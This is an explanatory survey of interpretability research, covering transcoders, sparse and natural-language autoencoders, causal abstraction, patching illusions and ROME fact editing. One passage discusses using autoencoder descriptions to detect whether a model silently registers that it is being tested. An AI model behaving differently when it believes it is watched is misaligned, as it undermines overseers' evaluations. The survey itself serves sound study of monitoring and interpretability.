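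For real language models, the evidence is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained under matched conditions had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, a small model from Google, nearly all of the attribution for the model's top prediction fell on the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but was spread evenly across layers with a per-layer one. The two Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

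The two versions also conflicted on how Gemma 2 completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer circuit looked like pure memorisation, while the per-layer circuit combined units for selling with units for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers steered the verb units in the negative direction, the model predicted "selling" instead, and a similar shift occurred on an invented licence. This is evidence that the verb step, which had no counterpart in the cross-layer circuit, is real. The researchers concede that it doesn't prove the per-layer account is right overall, because nobody knows the model's actual mechanism.

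### How many accounts fit, and does it matter?

This kind of ambiguity also arises outside transcoders. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when run on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations.

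Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only in connections that hardly matter, so there are fewer than 85 really different explanations. The differences between the labellings are harder to dismiss, because they assign different logic to the same neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

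They leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique, since several may work equally well for prediction or control. Readers of the cross-layer work raised the same point. One asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the model disagree, and added that a wrong mechanism matters only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that, as with the sorting programs, different methods of multiplication give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so matching the mechanism requires more than agreement on new inputs. The researcher answered a similar comment by saying that a transcoder is supposed to show how the model solved the task, not just reconstruct its outputs.

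The objection is fair if people only want to predict what the unaltered model will do. But they also use these accounts to decide what to monitor or change inside a model, and then the mechanism matters. In the Boolean example, the transcoder's circuit implies that the second layer does not need the first layer's results, but cutting that connection breaks the model. The two accounts of the software licence also suggest different behaviour on a reworded licence, so we could in principle use the commenter's own standard to decide between them.

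### Tests against known features

Researchers have also measured how often a good reconstruction recovers the right parts. One tool they test is the sparse autoencoder, which is closely related to the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from those same activations, so it describes what the layer represents rather than how the layer computes it.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward part can be active at a time, so that part's output is a sum of at most 8 known vectors, one per active neuron. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving both the right number of units and the right sparsity. For each neuron's vector, they found the closest learned vector and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical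 directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| | Reconstruction error (0 is best) | Average similarity to the true vectors (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The same tool is better on both scores, and the ranking held under other sparsity settings. But even with an error of 1%, the transcoder was well short of the true vectors, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is clearly better than chance, because the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24. The model was trained only on simple children's stories, so the figures may not hold for larger models.

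In artificial data, the gap between the scores can be much wider. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations by adding up a few vectors at a time from a list of 3,200, some of which were used far more often than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the vectors while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all from among those used most often. Because about 29% of the variance was left unexplained, this is a weaker challenge to near-perfect reconstructions like those in the table.

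Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. On activations from Gemma 2, one such version explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for its fully trained counterpart. Another scored 0.88, against 0.90, on a test of whether a language model could predict from a short description when a unit is active. The limit still left room to learn, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. When the directions were completely frozen, the explained variance dropped to 58%. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general, whose practical usefulness is a separate question. They did not run the comparison on transcoders.

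### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the sparse units with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and generates a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and the trained autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in *h*.

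Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. They keep it readable by first training both copies on Claude's summaries of the texts behind the activations, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting from that style. It is harder to make the descriptions true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

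*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, comparing an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one whose initial summaries were deliberately false. The second explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for the first, although a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as true of the text, against 7.6%. This is partly because even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that last word, reached 67%, so this one accurate detail may account for most of the variance explained. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details being true, yet it explained less of the variance, at 61%.

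The same experiments show that reconstruction training does have some influence on content. When the initial summaries all ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped that sentence within the first 12% of the training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so it is more likely to remain.

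Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the general argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description might first link an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then add that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. The second part makes a claim about what the activation does, but it improves the score only by moving the reconstruction closer to the target. A false claim whose wording moved the reconstruction just as close would score just as well. Šekrst and Geld therefore want developers to report identifying and explanatory claims separately, and to test a sample of the explanatory ones by intervening on the model.

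The developers' position is closer to this than the critique's title suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box that could infer more than the activation contains. They recommend reading its descriptions for recurring themes, treating these as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. This led the team to search for and find training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The team also used the reconstructor to intervene on the model. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, made related changes, and added the resulting difference in activations to the model. This changed the rhyme of a couplet about half the time.

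The remaining disagreement is about claims that nobody can check as directly, such as whether a model has registered that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mention testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use. Making the prompts more realistic reduced these mentions, and steering the model's activations raised or lowered them in the intended direction. They conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness of a test, but not how strong it is. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state that tracks only how artificial a prompt looks would pass the same checks. Separating the two would require prompts that look artificial but come from real use, or realistic ones that contain clear evidence of a test.

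## If intervening on a part changes the output as predicted, has the mechanism been found?

An activation can follow a concept closely on every input and still not affect the answer, for instance because no later layer uses it. Intervening changes the activation while the input stays the same, so any change in the output must come from the activation.

Suppose someone claims that a part of a network carries out a particular step. If the part is necessary, ablating it should remove the behaviour. If it is sufficient, patching in its signal from another run should reproduce that run's behaviour. Patching random directions of the same size should not have the same effect, because the effect should be specific to the part. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) mention earlier evidence that normally inactive backup components can take over after an ablation,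 making a part the model uses look unnecessary. Their own result concerns the opposite error, in which a patch succeeds on a part the model does not seem to use.

### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe it using a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. For every intervention *i* on the network that has a counterpart ω(*i*) in the algorithm, the following must hold:

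τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*)

One of their examples is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. A natural algorithm computes *L*, whether the left pair matches, and *R*, whether the right pair matches, and then answers "yes" if *L* = *R*. To test whether a network works this way, researchers use interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a prediction attached:

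1. Run the network on a base input, such as AA BC. *L* is true and *R* is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, such as DE FF. *L* is false and *R* is true, so the answer is again "no".
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations that supposedly hold *L* with their values from the source run.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. Now *L* and *R* are both false, so it answers "yes".

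The swap succeeds if the network also answers "yes". Neither input gives that answer by itself, so the swap can't succeed just by carrying over the source's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed:

IIA = swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's / all swaps

IIA is a score for causal effect, and the algorithm supplies the predictions. It depends on where researchers look for *L*, which need not be in any particular set of neurons. In a network trained on this task, an earlier study found no set of neurons that fitted, but rotating the axes of a layer's activations was enough. The study used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the rotation to make the swaps succeed. In the simplest case it finds a single direction *v* of length 1, and the patch changes the activations *h* only along that direction:

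*h*(patched) = *h*(base) + [*v*·*h*(source) − *v*·*h*(base)] *v*

### A successful patch on an unused route

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input *x* into three activations and then an output:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, output = *h*₃ + 2*h*₂

The output always equals *x*, and the obvious explanation is that *h*₃ carries *x* to the output. The output does not depend on *h*₁. It would change if *h*₂ changed, but *h*₂ is zero on every input.

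With *x* = 3 as the source and *x* = 1 as the base, we can now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), which has no *h*₃ component. Scaled to length 1, this direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projection onto it is 3/√2 for the source activations (3, 0, 3) and 1/√2 for the base activations (1, 0, 1). The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) to the base activations. The result is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

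| What the patch replaces | Activations after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| *h*₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) has the full predicted effect, for this pair of inputs and for any other. Its information about *x* comes from *h*₁, and its influence on the output comes from *h*₂. It also passes a necessity test, since setting the projection to zero in the base run gives activations of (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0. But the last row of the table shows that the direction is not the real mechanism, because patching *h*₁ and *h*₂ together replaces everything the direction contains and has no effect.

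Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The model has to register whether the repeated name came first or second, and earlier work had traced this information to attention heads, with no significant contribution from the feed-forward part of layer 8. DAS still found a direction in that part. Patching this direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders removed 46.7% of the logit difference on average, but patching the whole feed-forward activation, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%.

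Many such directions can exist because the layer's output weights reduce 3,072 numbers to 768, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation with no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and still removed 127.5% after the same treatment.

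### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Since 2*h*₂ equals (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂), the small network's output is also

*h*₃ + (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

On ordinary inputs this is *x* + *x* − *x*. The patch along (1, 1, 0) changes the middle term and gives 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. On this reading, the network copies its input in more than one way, and the patch has found one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the labels in the small example are artificial, because rotating the axes can give (1, 1, 0) the role of *h*₃. They argue that GPT-2 is different because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

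Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions would reject *h*₃ itself. The part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector without rescaling raises the output only from 1 to 1.4. But the patching formula needs a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the patched activations are (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the output is 3, so *h*₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss worse, but it improves the loss. This doesn't show that the test works on the small network, because (1, 1, 0) also passes after rescaling. With only one output number, every direction that affects the output has the same relevant part once rescaled. GPT-2's feed-forward layer is a fairer test case because it has 768 outputs.

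Wu and colleagues also object, on more practical grounds, that the patch in GPT-2's feed-forward part changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can halve without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the logit difference in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component matters if patching it reliably halves the difference, even if that alone can't change the answer. They also report the illusion in factual recall, where the same arithmetic could let an edit succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. Wu and colleagues give this evidence little weight because each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts and only had to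 make the model give the source prompt's answer.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The model either doesn't use the route through (1, 1, 0) or uses it alongside another route that cancels its effect. In both cases, the successful patch shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the output ordinarily depends on it.

### What if the map can be anything?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can mislead even when the map is a rotation. *Parasite Features*, published in November 2026, gives conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features to imitate a hypothesised variable. It also warns that more flexible maps increase the risk, with an example in which the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

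Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, take flexibility to its limit. They prove that if researchers may use any invertible map, linear or not, they can align a network perfectly with any algorithm for its task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it;
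- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer. A map can therefore identify the input from the activations and assign the values that the algorithm would compute at each step. After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The algorithm is then contained in the map, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

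The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that stores the first object and computes everything else in one step. Their flexible map, a small neural network, stayed near 50% IIA. When they cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map passed 99% on those examples, so it could memorise them but not learn a general solution.

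Elsewhere, flexible maps succeeded too easily. In one experiment the researchers planted the ground truth by training a network to use a particular algorithm. The two candidates always give the same output:

- (*a* AND *b*) OR (*b* AND *c*)
- *b* AND (*a* OR *c*)

When the network had learned to compute the intermediate steps of the first formula, a linear map gave almost 100% IIA for that formula and about 75% for the second. When it had learned the steps of the second, the linear map gave almost 100% for the second and about 65% for the first. A restricted linear map can therefore be used to distinguish two mechanisms that output match cannot. With a flexible map, the difference in scores nearly disappeared in both cases.

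In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They tested an algorithm for the IOI task that registers the order of the names and then picks the corresponding one. A flexible map reached 100% IIA on unseen sentences at every model size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Untrained models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's last condition, so the result goes beyond what the theorem covers.

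However, the unseen sentences reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, they found no alignment in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the flexible map still reached 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well. The perfect score on random weights therefore seems to depend on familiar names. This makes the result weaker than it first appears, but it is still a serious warning about IIA scores from tests that reuse names.

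### Do limits on the map solve the problem?

Philosophers have long worried that loose definitions of implementation let almost any system implement almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They still regard alignment under an unrestricted map as a minimal definition of implementation, because the map specifies exactly how to control the network. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

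On their account, a good explanation lets us predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the two-pair task with shapes and faces by computing *L* and *R*, the child should also manage with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. We can make the same kind of prediction from a network's algorithm only if the network itself sorts new inputs into the right variables. When a complicated map fitted to old inputs does all the sorting, there is little reason to expect new inputs to be sorted correctly. Limits on the map therefore contribute to the explanation, and the failure on new names in the untrained model is what we would expect on this view. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle new variants of a task.

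This is a good answer to the claim that causal abstraction is empty, but it doesn't say which limits to choose. Geiger and colleagues expect the right ones to differ between systems and tasks, while Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Restricting maps to linear ones isn't always enough, since Sutter and colleagues found linear maps whose IIA was higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps may have learned some of the task themselves. In the small network, testing new inputs wouldn't expose the direction (1, 1, 0), because it works for every pair of inputs, but patching the larger component that contains it does.

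### The same curve from a different mechanism

Other models can also reproduce an intervention result without having the mechanism that made it interesting. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Transcoder units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing those units and activating one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break, so a graph of effect against position had a single spike several words before the rhyme.

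*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) tested this on seven combinations of four small open models and publicly available cross-layer transcoders. All seven produced a single spike. But in six, the spike was at the last position of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it was one position earlier. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The spike was large enough to change the generated text in only two combinations, where the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

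Jacopin tested whether the spike was specific to the rhyme units by activating random transcoder units instead. Most of these also had their largest effect at the last position, on whichever word they promoted, but that word's probability never exceeded 0.3%. The spike therefore occurs at the last position mostly because any such push has the most effect there, and only its size is specific to the rhyme units. The units that the intervention was meant to suppress were also inactive at that position, so the intervention could not suppress them there and only pushed the model towards one word and away from others.

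A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model little to plan, so Jacopin also let the models write the whole last line and intervened at the line break before it. In Gemma 2, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose only from 21 to 38, or from 17 to 23 excluding lines that ended in the injected word itself.

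In the last experiment, which used no transcoder, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the final word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Patching the entire activation at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, produced the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so the information was present, but it did not determine the rhyme.

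Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation. The open models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other researchers have found that signs of planning increase with model size. Jacopin also chose transcoder units by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a completed line. The open-model tests could therefore have missed units that represent a plan. Patching the whole activation avoids that problem, but Jacopin could run that experiment only on Gemma 2, because Llama 3.2 rarely rhymed on the poems the experiment required.

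## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell you where to edit it?

Patching an activation affects a single run, whereas editing the weights changes the model permanently. Researchers have often located the weights that seem to hold a fact, edited them, and taken the changed answer as confirmation that the fact was there. They infer where to edit from where the fact is stored, and then infer where it was stored from the success of the edit. Either inference could fail without the other.

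### Tracing a fact through the model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts. It uses the same three runs as ordinary activation patching, but the second run adds noise instead of altering the prompt. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" makes "Seattle" less likely. The restored run keeps the noise but resets one activation, at one word and one layer, to its clean value.

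If *P* is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)

indirect effect = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

A large indirect effect means the restored activation carries much of the information used to produce the answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers contributed most at this position, peaking at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

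An activation at layer 15 includes what earlier layers computed, so a large effect there doesn't show that the weights of layer 15 hold the fact. To narrow down the location, Meng and colleagues restored activations while freezing the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those in higher layers mostly kept it. This suggested that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

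### Writing a new fact into the weights

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of a feed-forward layer as a memory. The activations of the layer's neurons form a key *k*, and a weight matrix *W* turns the key into an output, or value, *v* = *Wk*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes a key *k*′ for the Space Needle by averaging the neurons' activations at the end of the name over 50 short, random opening texts.
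2. It searches for a value *v*′ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that *k*′ now produces *v*′:

Ŵ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*′)(*C*⁻¹*k*′)ᵀ / [(*C*⁻¹*k*′)ᵀ*k*′]

The formula uses the matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, to protect other memories. *C* records which keys usually occur together and with which strengths. Suppose a layer with a single output number has two equally common keys, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and we want to raise the output for the first by 4. Adding 4 × (1, 0) to the weights would also raise the output for the second by 2.4. With *C*, the formula adds 4 × (1, −0.75) instead. The first output still rises by 4, but the second changes by 4 × (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 0. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so the formula can reduce this interference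 but not remove it.

The division can also go wrong. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a tool for exploring edits, to change China's continent to Antarctica in a model. The denominator and the size of the update were about a thousand times outside their normal ranges, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Earlier work had linked such collapses to subjects that are a single token (a word or piece of a word) at the start of the prompt, as "China" was here.

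### What counts as a successful edit?

Meng and colleagues tested ROME partly on CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false replacement. One edit, for example, should make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. False targets are useful in an experiment because the model is unlikely to have learned them already, so a new answer must come from the edit. But success then means only that the edit caused the output to change, and each successful edit makes the model wrong about one more fact.

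The other usual tests check whether the edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves unrelated answers alone, but they don't check whether the target is true either. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still defines success as the edited model ranking the target first. Its example target for the prompt "The president of the United States is" is "Joe Biden", so an edit that produced this answer would count as a success even though Biden had been out of office for almost two years.

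In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used true targets instead. They collected questions a model had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers, so a successful edit also made the model more accurate about the world. They then compared the usual way of scoring edits with the usual way of scoring question answering.

The usual test uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer so far, regardless of what it would have written. Suppose the target is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model would begin with "Walter". The test marks the first word wrong, supplies "Horacio", and gives credit if the model continues with "Coppola". It also cuts the output to the length of the target, which hides anything the model would have added. In free generation, the model continues from its own words and determines where the output ends.

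These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had failed before editing, from Yang and colleagues:

| Editing method | Usual scoring | Question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT (ROME spread over several layers) | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND (a second network computes the edit) | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE (added memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% |
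| GRACE (added memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% |

WISE and GRACE look better than ROME under the usual scoring but come last in the harder test, mainly because models edited with them give the right answer and then continue with wrong information. Free generation explains only part of the drop, since the harder test also adds instructions to the prompt and uses a language model as the judge. In Llama 3, the added instructions alone lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, but ROME's only from 98.5% to 93.0%. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, average success in the harder test dropped to about 10%.

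### From location to editing

If causal tracing shows where to edit a fact, edits should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is larger. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing effects with edit success only on averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

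For each fact and layer, they measured two things. One was the tracing effect as a share of the total effect. If the probability of the right answer is 0.923 in the clean run, 0.001 in the corrupted run and 0.400 in the restored run, this share is 0.399 / 0.922, or 43%. The other was the success of a ROME edit at that layer:

rewrite score = (*p*(after) − *p*(before)) / (1 − *p*(before))

where *p* is the probability of the false target. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in this score they could explain. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing and success was even slightly negative, at −0.13.

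Much of the variance behind the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That leaves tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other editing problems, such as erasing a fact or strengthening a true one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect added at most 3.2%. The link was clearest when an edit had to bring out the true answer despite noise on the subject, a task almost identical to the tracing experiment.

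Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits how ROME works, because its second step searches for an output at the chosen layer that produces the target. That layer only has to be able to influence the answer, whether or not it stores the old fact. Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact is also consistent with this.

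The traced location may also be unstable. Benz and colleagues traced the same fact about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three different wordings:

| Prompt, to be completed with "Paris" | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

For a fact about the Space Needle, rewording moved the layer from 18 to 14. These are only two facts, chosen as demonstrations, and a model may well use different layers for different wordings. Whether or not it does, the instability is a problem for anyone choosing one layer to edit.

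Some researchers skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at a software library's default layer. In another of Benz and colleagues' examples, the default was layer 17 but tracing pointed to layer 7, and editing at either layer gave similar results.

Tracing is still useful. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. Their regressions are evidence against using a fact's own trace to choose which layer to edit. But they measured the probability of the target, so the regressions don't show whether tracing would predict success in free generation.

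### From editing to location

Hase and colleagues' results already weaken the reverse inference, that a fact is stored where an edit succeeds. If ROME succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference more directly, using truthfulness in general instead of single facts.

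They started by repeating an earlier procedure on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Then they shifted each selected head's activations along the difference between its average activations for true and false answers. The model's answers became more truthful, while applying the same procedure to random sets of 16 heads often had no noticeable effect. One might reasonably conclude that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

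This comparison is biased because the procedure uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the shift. A head with a poor probe probably gets a noisy shift, so an edit there may fail because the shift is bad. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each location. They used pairs of true and false answers and rewarded the model for raising the probability of the true answer relative to the false one.

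Trained edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but trained edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. When 24 randomly chosen heads were each edited alone, five matched the fully tuned model, and none of those five had an accurate probe. Since edits in several separate places control the behaviour equally well, controlling it from one of them is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

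The single-head result is slightly less striking than it sounds. Each trained edit adds a vector at the chosen head, but the vector's strength depends on the activations of all the heads in the same layer, so the edit can use information from outside the head. Edits at the selected heads also remained slightly better at changing the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, so those heads may be special in some way that doesn't matter for what the model writes.

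A model may also process an edited fact differently from an ordinary one. Benz and colleagues tracked GPT-2 XL's top-ranked word at each layer as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". Before the edit, "South", from "South Africa", first ranked top at layer 42. After a ROME edit to make the answer "Germany", that word ranked top by layer 24. They take this to suggest that the edit did not simply update the old knowledge. This is only weak evidence, because ordinary facts also vary in how early the answer appears. For the Space Needle, "Seattle" was already among the top ten candidates at layer 2 or 3.

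### Planting facts in chosen weights

When tracing and editing disagree in an ordinary model, we can't tell which is at fault. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* by choosing where to store the information. Their INJ test used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether localisation methods could identify those neurons.

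Chang and colleagues compared five methods. Hard Concrete and Slimming come from network pruning, which removes parts a network can do without. Zero-Out removes neurons one at a time, integrated gradients accumulates gradients as the activations rise from zero, and Activations picks the neurons with the largest contributions. In GPT-2 XL, with 1% of neurons planted and 1% selected, Hard Concrete found 29.7% of the planted neurons and Slimming 19.3%. Zero-Out and integrated gradients found about 4% each and Activations 2.1%, compared with 1% for random guessing. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, Hard Concrete found 76.4% when it could select 5% of the neurons.

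The DEL test uses text that models memorised in ordinary training, such as famous quotations and software licences. Researchers switch off the neurons that a method identifies and check whether the model forgets that text but remembers others. Switching off a neuron is a more demanding test of location than an edit, because it can only remove the neuron's contribution, not write in a new answer. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons identified by the Hard Concrete method made the Pythia model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But every method also damaged the memory of other texts, so the neurons were not specific to one text.

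Overall, DEL and INJ ranked the five methods in the same order, although Hard Concrete and Slimming swapped places in some of the INJ results. This agreement gives some reason to trust removal as a test of location, at least for memorised text, which is useful because DEL can run on ordinary models and INJ can't. The tests did not include causal tracing, so they leave open how accurately it locates planted facts.

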